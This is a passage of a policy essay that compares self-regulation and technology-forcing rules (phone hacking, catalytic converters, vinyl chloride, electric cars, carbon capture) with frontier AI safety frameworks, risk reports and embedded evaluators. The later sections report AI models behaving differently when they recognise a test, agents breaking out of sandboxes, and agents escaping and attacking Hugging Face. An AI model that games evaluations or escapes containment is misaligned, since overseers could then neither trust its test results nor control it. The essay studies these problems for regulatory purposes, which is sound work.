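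In January 2007 a court jailed a reporter from the *News of the World*, a Sunday tabloid, and a private investigator for listening to the voicemail messages of members of the royal household. The Press Complaints Commission (PCC) looked into the affair but did not question Andy Coulson, the paper's former editor, because he had resigned. In 2009 *The Guardian* reported that the hacking had been far more widespread. The PCC responded with a report that found no evidence that the *News of the World* had misled it and criticized *The Guardian*'s story. The PCC withdrew its report in July 2011, after news broke that the tabloid had hacked the phone of a murdered schoolgirl, Milly Dowler. The owner closed the paper within days.

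Lord Justice Leveson, who led the public inquiry that followed, reported in November 2012 that the PCC had never really been a regulator. In his view it handled complaints, sometimes usefully, but lacked independence and the powers to investigate or punish. He recommended a new body with no serving editors that could fine a publisher up to 1% of its turnover, capped at £1 million.

Most large publishers instead set up their own successor, the Independent Press Standards Organisation, in 2014. It can impose fines of up to £1 million but imposed none in its first ten years. Parliament had passed a rule that would have made it expensive for publishers to stay outside an officially recognized regulator, but no government brought it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

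The police and the courts did punish people. Coulson went to prison in 2014, and the tabloid's owner has paid very large sums to settle victims' claims. But state enforcement had at first failed too. Phone hacking had been a crime throughout, yet the police left most of the evidence they seized in 2006 unexamined for years.

Some newsrooms did not follow the practice that the code described, so this is not a case of an established practice failing for lack of sanctions. At the *News of the World*, reporters routinely hacked phones, and those who got stories that way did well. Editors criticized breaches of the code in public, which is the usual evidence that people accept a standard, but some of them tolerated or encouraged those breaches in private. A regulator that had surveyed editors about their standards would have learned very little about what reporters did.

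### Who joins, and who keeps a promise

Comparisons across many firms can test some of what these histories suggest. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programs, covering more than 4,000 American firms that made or distributed chemicals, textiles or paper. Dirtier firms were more likely to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Lenox (2003) notes in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that the programs that avoided attracting polluters had a record of expelling members. He thinks the threat of expulsion keeps out firms that want to be seen as members without doing what the program requires.

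That explanation is plausible, but four programs are too few to confirm it. The programs differed in other ways, and an association whose members mostly follow the rules already may find it easier to expel the occasional violator.

Joining a self-regulation program does not guarantee that a firm will do what it promised. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to policing themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

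The findings about inspections and threats seem at first to conflict. A manager who volunteers may take the promise seriously, while one who makes it under threat may do only enough to end the threat. Officials may also have threatened the plants they already distrusted. Either way, the study suggests that close inspection helps honest firms keep their promises, and that self-policing is a poor remedy for firms with bad records. Short and Toffel conclude that self-policing cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

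### Reading the cases together

The cases suggest that conduct rules can be enforced before a shared practice exists. NIH enforced rules for bacteria that did not exist when scientists first proposed the rules, and INPO held utilities to standards that many of them had never met. The British press had agreed standards for decades but could not enforce them. However, both successful bodies borrowed from established practice in related fields, INPO from the navy and NIH from germ laboratories. Rule-makers whose own field lacks an established practice may benefit from doing the same.

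These cases also count against leaving firms to police each other without outside help. In the nuclear and DNA cases, a public body could close a plant or cut off a grant, but the chemical association and the PCC had no comparable power behind their codes. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Lenox, lists outside coercion and impartial checks among the features that effective programs share. FINRA, which the SEC oversees, fits this description.

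In the chemical studies, however, accidents probably fell without any real penalty, because safer plants saved their owners money. Later, outside certification had no measurable effect on accidents or pollution. An impartial check seems to achieve little if it examines paperwork and the firm risks nothing by performing badly. The state pollution-planning laws did better, as measured by the same kind of release data, even though plants did not have to carry out their plans. Penalties therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Those laws covered every large user of toxic chemicals in a state, including firms that would never have volunteered.

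Sanctions therefore seem to matter most where a rule costs a firm more than it saves and where outsiders cannot easily see a breach. Much of AI safety testing meets both conditions, which suggests that a voluntary standards body run by developers would be better at spreading methods that save its members trouble than at making them delay a profitable release.

Four famous cases cannot establish this firmly. The nuclear industry had few firms, little competition, a strong regulator and a supply of naval officers all at once, so we cannot separate their effects. The outcomes are also hard to compare, because pounds of solvent, emergency shutdowns and hacked phones have no common scale. Historians also tend to write about programs that followed a disaster or ended in a scandal. They are much less likely to have studied an industry whose firms agreed on a rule and then quietly kept it or gave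 up after two years.

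## Whether a rule can demand what no firm yet does

The people who wrote rules for reactors and gene splicing could borrow from related fields. Governments have sometimes gone further and required results that no firm in an industry had achieved. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, describe this strategy as setting a standard that firms cannot meet with existing technology. If enforceable rules need an established practice behind them, technology-forcing rules should fail, because no firm complies with them when they become law.

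### How such a rule works

A technology-forcing rule sets a target beyond present practice, with a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and usually offers some relief to firms that show the target is impossible. Suppose six frontier developers hire professional hackers to try to steal their models, and the best-protected developer holds out for three days. A legislature could give every developer two years to become able to hold out for thirty days, and bar any that fail from selling new models. A developer could get one extra year by proving that it had tried hard and that no available method would work.

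The legislature would leave the choice of method to firms. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 likewise let carmakers develop a device or license one (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016). An outside supplier can therefore make money by being the first to solve the problem.

Allowing a delay when a firm cannot comply makes the rule fairer. Two years' warning is ample notice, but Hart thought fair punishment also requires the ability to obey, which a firm lacks if it would fail whatever it did. But a firm that expects a delay has less reason to spend money on complying, and it usually knows more than the regulator about what is possible.

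### Ninety percent by 1975

A catalytic converter uses a chemical coating to turn pollutants in a car's exhaust into harmless gases. In 1957, American carmakers' own researchers called it the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, a cause of smog, according to Dexter's *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (1979). The companies did not put converters in mass-produced cars until the 1975 models.

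The carmakers had also been wrong before about what they could do. In March 1964 they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could fit controls of their own design to the 1966 models. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* recounts that the Justice Department sued the four largest companies in 1969 for conspiring to delay emission controls, and that the case ended in a settlement.

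The 1970 act required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. A strict limit on nitrogen oxides was to follow in 1976. Companies could not sell a model that failed. They could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a single one-year suspension, but only if the delay was essential to the public interest and they had made every good-faith effort to comply. They also had to show that the technology was unavailable, and they could not get the suspension if a National Academy of Sciences study indicated otherwise.

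Five companies applied in the spring of 1972. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had data on 500 test cars. Only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which a car had to keep meeting them. He predicted that the technology would be ready in time and refused all five applications.

In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA administrator. The judges agreed that the EPA could count on improvements that engineers had not finished yet. But they distinguished prediction from prophecy, and thought the EPA's forecast depended on too many unexplained assumptions. The forecast rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car. For the GM car, the EPA took emissions from cars without converters and calculated how they would perform with a converter tested mainly on Fords.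 It also predicted that the Ford's emissions would fall by nearly a fifth as the car aged, while the National Academy of Sciences' method multiplied emissions by 2.5 to account for aging.

The court divided the burden of proving impossibility between the companies and the EPA. The companies had to produce their test results first, because only they had them. Once those results suggested the limits could not be met, the EPA had to show its more optimistic prediction was reliable.

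George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that wrongly refusing the delay was less risky than wrongly granting it. If the limits proved impossible, the agency could relax them later, but if it suspended achievable limits, it probably could not restore them once companies had relied on the suspension. The judges replied that relaxing the limits late would hurt the most advanced company, and Ford seemed to be ahead of GM. If Ford equipped its factories for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them so that GM could keep selling cars, Ford would be selling cars that cost more and drove worse.

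They also doubted that the EPA would ever use its main penalty. About one American job in seven depended on cars, so nobody expected the agency to shut the industry down. A year's delay would do little environmental harm, because 1974 cars already polluted far less than cars without emission controls.

Ruckelshaus granted the year's delay in April 1973. His decision, printed in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), set interim limits strict enough to force converters onto every new passenger car shipped to California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Companies would learn to mass-produce converters there before using them everywhere. The limits changed as follows, in grams per mile:

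| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Original limits for 1975 (1976 for nitrogen oxides) | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Volvo's test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Final limits under the 1977 amendments | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

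GM put converters on all its 1975 cars, while Chrysler put them on 75% and Ford on 70%. The converters added about $110 to the price of a car. Congress and the EPA still postponed the full limits three more times, once because of an unfounded fear that converters would emit dangerous sulfates. In June 1976, while American carmakers were calling the original limits impossible, California's regulators announced that Volvo had met all three. Its cars used a new converter that treated all three pollutants together, and got better mileage than dirtier Volvos. Even so, Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit the next year.

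New cars first met the amended limits in 1981, according to EPA's *Milestones*. That was six years late, but a car that met the limits emitted about 95% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than one without controls. The rule was probably the main reason for the reduction, since carmakers had known about converters for more than a decade and had not put them into production.

### One part per million

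In January 1974 the manufacturer B. F. Goodrich reported that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of a very rare liver cancer. They had been making the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride gas. The limit on the gas in workplace air was then 500 parts per million (ppm). OSHA, the workplace safety agency, cut it to 50 ppm in April and then proposed a level too low to detect, which in practice meant about 1 ppm.

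The plastics industry's trade association replied that plants could not operate under such a rule, and offered to reach an average of 10 ppm by October 1976. It had also commissioned a study, and the trade magazine article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* reported the result in August 1974. The study forecast that the country would lose up to 2.2 million jobs and $90 billion of production a year if every PVC resin plant closed at once. This was not a forecast of what the rule would cost. OSHA's own consultant also thought 1 ppm could not be achieved, and put the total cost of compliance at around $1 billion.

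OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit for vinyl chloride although it admitted that it had no evidence of any manufacturer reaching that level, and that any estimate of the lowest feasible level involved "subjective judgment." But Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months. The Second Circuit appeals court upheld the rule in *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). The judges held that the government could require new technology and was not "restricted by the status quo." If a plant could not reach 1 ppm through engineering, it could give its workers respirators, and companies could ask OSHA to amend the rule. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said the opinion dealt "almost cursorily" with whether the industry could comply.

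The industry did comply within 18 months. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) puts the cost at $228–278 million, about a quarter of the consultant's estimate. Most of the improvement came from known methods, such as sealing leaks, improving ventilation and automating work. Nobody had foreseen a "stripping" process that came to market within a year and made PVC production better as well as safer.

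Industries do not always exaggerate how hard a rule is to meet. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, also examined OSHA's 1978 limit on airborne lead. Smelters that recover lead from scrap had five years to cut airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50. OSHA counted partly on two new smelting technologies. The only American smelter to use one of them went bankrupt, and the other was still "on the horizon" in the 1990s. By 1994 most plants had not met even the old limit. They relied on respirators and better hygiene, and had invested at most $20 million of the $150 million OSHA had predicted.

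Workers' blood lead levels fell, so the rule did some good. The price of lead had also dropped sharply, and OSHA seems to have enforced the engineering requirement weakly. Still, the smelters needed processes that were not yet mature, while the PVC plants could achieve most of the required reduction with existing equipment.

### Cars without exhaust

California's regulators set a harder target in 1990. The California Air Resources Board's *2003 Zero Emission Vehicle Program Changes* (2004) lists the original requirements: 2% of the vehicles produced for sale in the state had to emit nothing by 1998, 5% by 2001 and 10% by 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the technology advanced more slowly than the board had expected, according to Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024).

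In 1996 the board dropped the targets for 1998 and 2001. Two years later it began to give partial credit for extremely clean cars that still had exhaust pipes. In 2001 it let large manufacturers meet the 10% requirement with only 2% true zero-emission cars, which the California Air Resources Board's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026) puts at 4,450 to 15,450 vehicles. In 2002 a federal judge blocked that version for the next two model years. The board's 2003 version gave large manufacturers the option of producing only 250 fuel-cell cars among them through 2008 and meeting the rest of the requirement with hybrids and similar cars.

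The major carmakers placed just over 4,000 battery cars in California between 1998 and 2003, but the original rule would have required roughly 100,000 in 2003 alone. The board still called the program a huge success for air quality because it encouraged hybrids and cleaner gasoline cars. That may be true, but the board was judging its own program by results other than its original target.

Zero-emission cars made up 29.1% of new car purchases in California in the third quarter of 2025 (Daily Bruin, 2025), 22 years after the 10% deadline, although some buyers were hurrying to claim a federal tax credit that ended that September. In the meantime, makers of phones and laptops, and later Chinese battery factories, had made lithium batteries much cheaper. The mandate may have kept engineers working on electric cars while sales were low, but it's hard to say how much sooner the cars arrived because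 of it.

The repeated changes also rewarded companies that waited. A manufacturer that had invested heavily in batteries in 1991 would have gained little over one that had lobbied for a weaker rule. The D.C. Circuit had worried about the same thing happening to Ford.

### "Adequately demonstrated"

Section 111 of the Clean Air Act takes a middle position. It requires the EPA to base limits for new factories and power plants on the best system of reducing emissions that is "adequately demonstrated," taking cost into account. Companies can meet the limit however they like.

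The D.C. Circuit explained the phrase in two other cases in 1973. In a case about cement plants, it held that the EPA could look to "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future." In a case about acid plants and coal-fired plants, it held that a system must be reasonably reliable and not exorbitantly costly, but that an industry need not already meet the limit routinely. One well-documented plant can therefore be strong evidence, but a laboratory experiment or a hope should not be enough.

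Carbon capture has become the main test of this standard. The technology removes carbon dioxide from a power plant's exhaust so that the operator can store it underground. In 2024 the EPA required some plants to cut their emissions by 2032 as much as they would by capturing 90% of their carbon dioxide. The rule covered coal plants that would still be running in 2039 and large new gas plants that run most of the time. When the EPA issued it, few power plants anywhere had captured carbon dioxide on a commercial scale.

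The EPA relied heavily on two carbon capture projects. Boundary Dam, a coal unit in Saskatchewan, had captured 90% of its carbon dioxide at times, but breakdowns kept its long-run average well below that. Petra Nova in Texas captured about 90% of the carbon dioxide in the part of the exhaust that it treated. Its owners shut the equipment down in 2020, when low oil prices made it unprofitable to use the captured gas to push oil out of the ground, and it restarted in 2023. Supporters could reasonably say that the chemistry worked and that later plants would avoid the breakdowns. The power companies could say that a system with this record was too unreliable for the electricity supply to depend on.

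The Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule in October 2024, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers would probably win on at least some points. In June 2025 the EPA, now under President Trump, proposed to repeal it, arguing in part that 90% capture had not been adequately demonstrated. The agency had reached opposite conclusions about largely the same plants in little more than a year. A standard that depends so much on officials' judgment can change with the government, so a company may prefer to wait for the next election instead of building what the standard requires.

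Under the middle position, a regulator could require a safeguard that one frontier AI developer had shown to work, even if the other five did not use it. That resembles Judge Hand's reasoning about the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, except that the regulator would announce the duty before anyone could breach it.

### A result that someone can measure

In all three main cases, an inspector could check the target. A laboratory can measure grams per mile, an air monitor can measure vinyl chloride, and anyone can count electric cars. Frontier AI has similar measures for some dangers. A staged theft shows how many days a developer's defenses last, and testers can count how often they get a model to give forbidden help with a weapon.

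No comparable number exists for the chance that a model will do something catastrophic on its own. Testers can count bad behavior in staged situations, but a model may behave differently if it recognizes the test, a problem nobody had fully solved by late 2026. In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research reported that special training had cut covert misbehavior by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which could explain part of the improvement.

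Car regulators have faced a similar problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and fully turned on the emissions controls only during it. Researchers who measured emissions on the road found that some of these cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone at its developer intending it. Checking models in ordinary use would help, but such checks are least likely to catch rare and catastrophic behavior.

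### A plausible way to get there

Converters and leak-proof pipes existed before the rules that made companies use them. Cheap, long-lasting car batteries did not exist in 1990, and the new lead-smelting processes never matured. A rule can demand more than anyone has achieved, but engineers should have some credible idea of how to meet it.

Banks and armies have long experience of protecting valuable data, and a developer that wanted its AI models to withstand attackers for thirty days instead of three could borrow many of their methods. Methods also exist for keeping agents inside a test environment. After the attack on Hugging Face, a legislature could reasonably require developers to run dangerous experiments on computers with no route to the internet, although some developers would complain that this makes agents harder to study.

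Ensuring that a highly capable model has no harmful aims is more like the battery problem, and perhaps worse. Battery researchers could at least measure how far a car went on one charge. AI developers have training methods that improve behavior, but no agreed way to show that the improvement will last in unfamiliar situations. A deadline might encourage more research, but developers still wouldn't know which research would succeed.

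### A regulator that can say no

The EPA could subpoena test data, question companies in public and ask the National Academy of Sciences for an independent view. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how the agency produced its own technical knowledge between 1972 and 1975 to decide whether to suspend the standards. The agency also heard from suppliers who had reason to contradict the carmakers. Engelhard, a converter manufacturer, announced in 1972 that one of its devices had lasted 50,000 miles and still met the 1975 limits. Ford objected that the test had used unusually clean fuel and oil. Engelhard's officials told the EPA that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for speaking up, which Chrysler denied.

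AI regulators have weaker versions of these advantages. CAISI, the federal testing unit, has some technical staff, but a state attorney general's office would struggle to judge a claim that no known method could contain a model. Outside testing groups know more, but most depend on developers for access, as Engelhard depended on carmakers for sales. Foreign competitors could be useful witnesses, as Volvo was. If one of six developers meets a target, the other five will struggle to argue that the target is impossible, though a small company could still argue that it cannot afford to meet it.

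An AI law could also divide the burden of proof as *International Harvester* did. A developer seeking a delay would first have to hand over all its relevant test results, including failures. The regulator would then have to explain any more optimistic prediction. It would still need expert staff, but the developer would have little to gain by withholding results.

### Acting too early or too late

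Waiting can let firms settle into habits they know are poor. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride in 1961, but the industry kept to 500 ppm until the government stepped in 13 years later. The industry learned in January 1973 that European experiments had found tumors in rats at 250 ppm, but it did not tell the federal research institute for occupational safety until July. AI companies could similarly settle on a few days of testing before each release, then plan their products and staffing around that schedule and lead customers to expect it.

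Acting early can commit an industry to a poor method, even when the law specifies only a result. Honda had an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Chrysler was developing one that burned fuel more completely. Both were promising, but neither suited the tighter limits on nitrogen oxides that followed. The judges in *International Harvester* noted that Congress had hoped companies would study new kinds of engines, but that they worked mostly on converters for the old kind. A short deadline encourages companies to add to their existing products. An AI rule that required very low rates of bad behavior in a fixed set of tests by 2028 might likewise push developers to train models for those tests instead of finding out why the models misbehave.

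Officials can reduce this risk by making early rules provisional, as the National Institutes of Health did with its DNA guidelines. But Allen's argument and the court's reply both apply to AI. Relaxing a target at the last minute penalizes the developer that took it most seriously, while waiting may leave the regulator facing harm that it cannot undo. The court thought a year's delay would do little harm because cars had already become much cleaner by 1974. That reason does not hold for AI, because a developer can release several more capable models in a year.

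Ruckelshaus's compromise may be the most useful precedent. He gave the industry its extra year but made it use the new device in one large market. An AI regulator could apply a demanding security target first to each developer's most capable model, then extend it to other models once the method was shown to work. This would make most sense for theft and escape, where testers can see whether a defense failed. For harmful aims, a fixed target would for now mostly reward models that are good at passing the test, and regulators would probably learn more from imposing a duty to investigate and publish the results.

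## How much common practice frontier AI developers have

People who think it is too early to punish frontier developers often assume that the companies share no practice a law could build on. Anyone can check part of that assumption by reading the safety frameworks that many developers have published. In 2026, a few outsiders also got enough access to see some of what the companies do in practice.

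### Twelve frameworks compared

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023. In such a framework, a developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, tests for them, and promises particular safeguards if a model has them. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and OpenAI followed in December. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies signed later.

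Only twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had not, and some of them, such as IBM and Samsung, were not competing to train the most capable models. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had less reason not to publish. No Chinese company is among the twelve.

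METR looked for nine elements in each policy:

| Element | Policies that include it | Companies whose policies lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
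| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six policies have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 of Abu Dhabi. This is more agreement than the skeptics suggest, and the six include most of the companies that a frontier law is aimed at. But two of the three elements that all the policies share, oversight and updating, commit a company to very little. Fewer policies include promises that could stop a launch or a training run.

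The policies also differ in which dangers they cover. In December 2025 only half of them dealt with AI that automates AI research. METR lists misalignment or loss of control as a covered threat for only three companies, Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI. OpenAI is not among them, and in July 2026 its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

### One student, several thresholds

Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons. The exception is Cohere's, which concentrates on matters such as malware and discrimination. If developers had a common standard for any risk, it would probably be for biological or chemical weapons.

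OpenAI's framework rates a model's capability as "High" if the model gives meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Magic, a small company that makes coding models, set its threshold for non-experts at a model that would let them synthesize a viable pandemic agent. Google DeepMind asks whether a model would add to the expected harm "at severe scale." Suppose a model could guide a chemistry student through making a known poison that might kill a dozen people. On the wording alone, that model could well cross OpenAI's threshold, but it would not cross Magic's, and Google DeepMind could reasonably argue that a dozen deaths are not harm at severe scale.

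The developers also promise different responses. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a "High" model, and also during development if a model reaches the next level, "Critical." Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards," and METR found conditions in Amazon's policy for halting a release but none for halting development. A judge would find no common rule in these documents for when a careful developer stops training a model.

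Developers also disagree, less visibly, about what to compare a model with. OpenAI's threshold compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, and Google's compares it with a world without generative AI. A company could instead ask how much danger its model adds to what is already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry group, describes both approaches and calls the choice an open question. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, but a moving one allows what the group calls "risk creep." For example, if five releases in a row each raised a novice's chance of success by 10% over the best model already on sale, every company could report a small added risk even though the novice's chance had risen by about 61% in total.

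### Whether developers do what they wrote

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it publishes long risk reports and has let METR review parts of them. Its record may therefore look worse than that of a company that discloses less.

The August 2026 edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered February to July. The company now rated the risk from misaligned models, whose aims their developers did not intend, as "low" instead of "very low." *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, points out that the company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automated filters it relies on to catch dangerous requests about chemistry and biology. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other lapses that the company disclosed, including that agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring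 or restrictions and that Anthropic trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run.

In these cases, the company was not doing what it thought it was doing. The methods may also fall short when staff follow them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's methods for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.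 The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

METR's reviews of how Anthropic assesses automated AI research follow a similar pattern. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think the evidence supported it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, METR again accepted that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since February. A revision may correct a badly worded threshold, but outsiders cannot easily distinguish that from changing the threshold as a model approaches it.

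A court could therefore find that a developer ran every test it had promised, and the public would still not know whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model. A rule that required this practice would be clear and feasible, but it might not protect anyone.

Evidence about several companies at once is scarcer. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the agents they use in-house, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The incidents in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) include agents breaking out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers run them. METR also contrasts its periodic assessment of a whole company with the usual standard of assessing one model at its public release. The attack on Hugging Face came the next month, from models that OpenAI had not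 released. Developers shared the practice of assessing models at release, which was too late to catch this attack.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 when METR compared them, and METR's *Published company policies* has since listed version 3.1. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the third version dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. He adds that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on models it uses in-house. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026).

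The third version did introduce the regular risk reports, which gave METR something to criticize. Anthropic replaced a promise about what it would do with a promise to explain what it was doing. The new promise is easier to keep and easier for an outsider to check.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some of their commitments conditional in 2025. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones, since a safeguard protects the public less if a competitor's model lacks it. Anthropic's policy had a comparable escape clause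 even before its third version. OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after the July attack, so its 2025 wording may not last.

Such clauses are better evidence that the companies agree conditionally than that they agree on nothing. A company that thought a safeguard pointless could leave it out and would not need a clause about rivals. Dworkin's churchgoers were still following a rule when they took off their hats, even though they did so partly because everyone else did.

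Conditional agreement is fragile, though. Six developers might each keep a costly safeguard as long as at least four of the other five do. If one drops it, the remaining five continue, because each still sees four others keeping it. If a second drops it, the remaining four each see only three others, so they all stop. OpenAI's clause is more sensitive, since a single careless rival is enough to trigger it, although the clause permits a change but does not require one.

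Penalizing the first company to drop a safeguard could keep others from following, so sanctions might help a common practice form. But escape clauses create a problem for laws that enforce each firm's own plan, because a developer that loosens a safeguard under its own escape clause is still following its plan.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Companies can also raise their commitments to match a competitor's. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access," so they could check whether the company followed its safety practices and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed, also committed companies to working with independent auditors or evaluators.

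Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reports that a METR team had started work at the company. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, but that evaluators could examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasizes that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can, however, require redactions.

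In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Anthropic had redacted nothing from the October review of misalignment, though the earlier terms would have let it block that review altogether, perhaps because METR had seen much less by then. Deeper access gives an evaluator better evidence for its conclusions, but when the developer redacts that evidence, the public is less able to check them.

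OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 16 November) named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

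Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot but thought OpenAI was retreating from Altman's pledge. By early December, Apollo said the limits might keep it from reaching a firm finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo could complain in public because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions of its work. Other evaluators would do well to ask for the same right, since a finding of no problems means little if readers don't know what the evaluators were unable to examine.

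Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The last point is the most serious, since a bank cannot dismiss its examiners and the nuclear industry's reviewers had a federal regulator behind them. But the conclusion seems too strong, because METR has publicly said that the evidence from a company it was reviewing was inadequate. METR can embarrass Anthropic, though it cannot make the company change anything.

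### Who should write the standards

Formal standards could supply some of the detail that the frameworks lack. Researchers at Oxford University argue that traditional standards bodies should handle settled issues and leave the frontier to other institutions. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, defends voluntary consensus standards, which interested parties write together and nobody has to adopt.

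Timing favors the Oxford position. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) typically needs about three years to write a standard, while Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 to 3.1 in well under a year. ISO's main standard for managing AI, published in December 2023, describes how an organization should run its AI work but contains no test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

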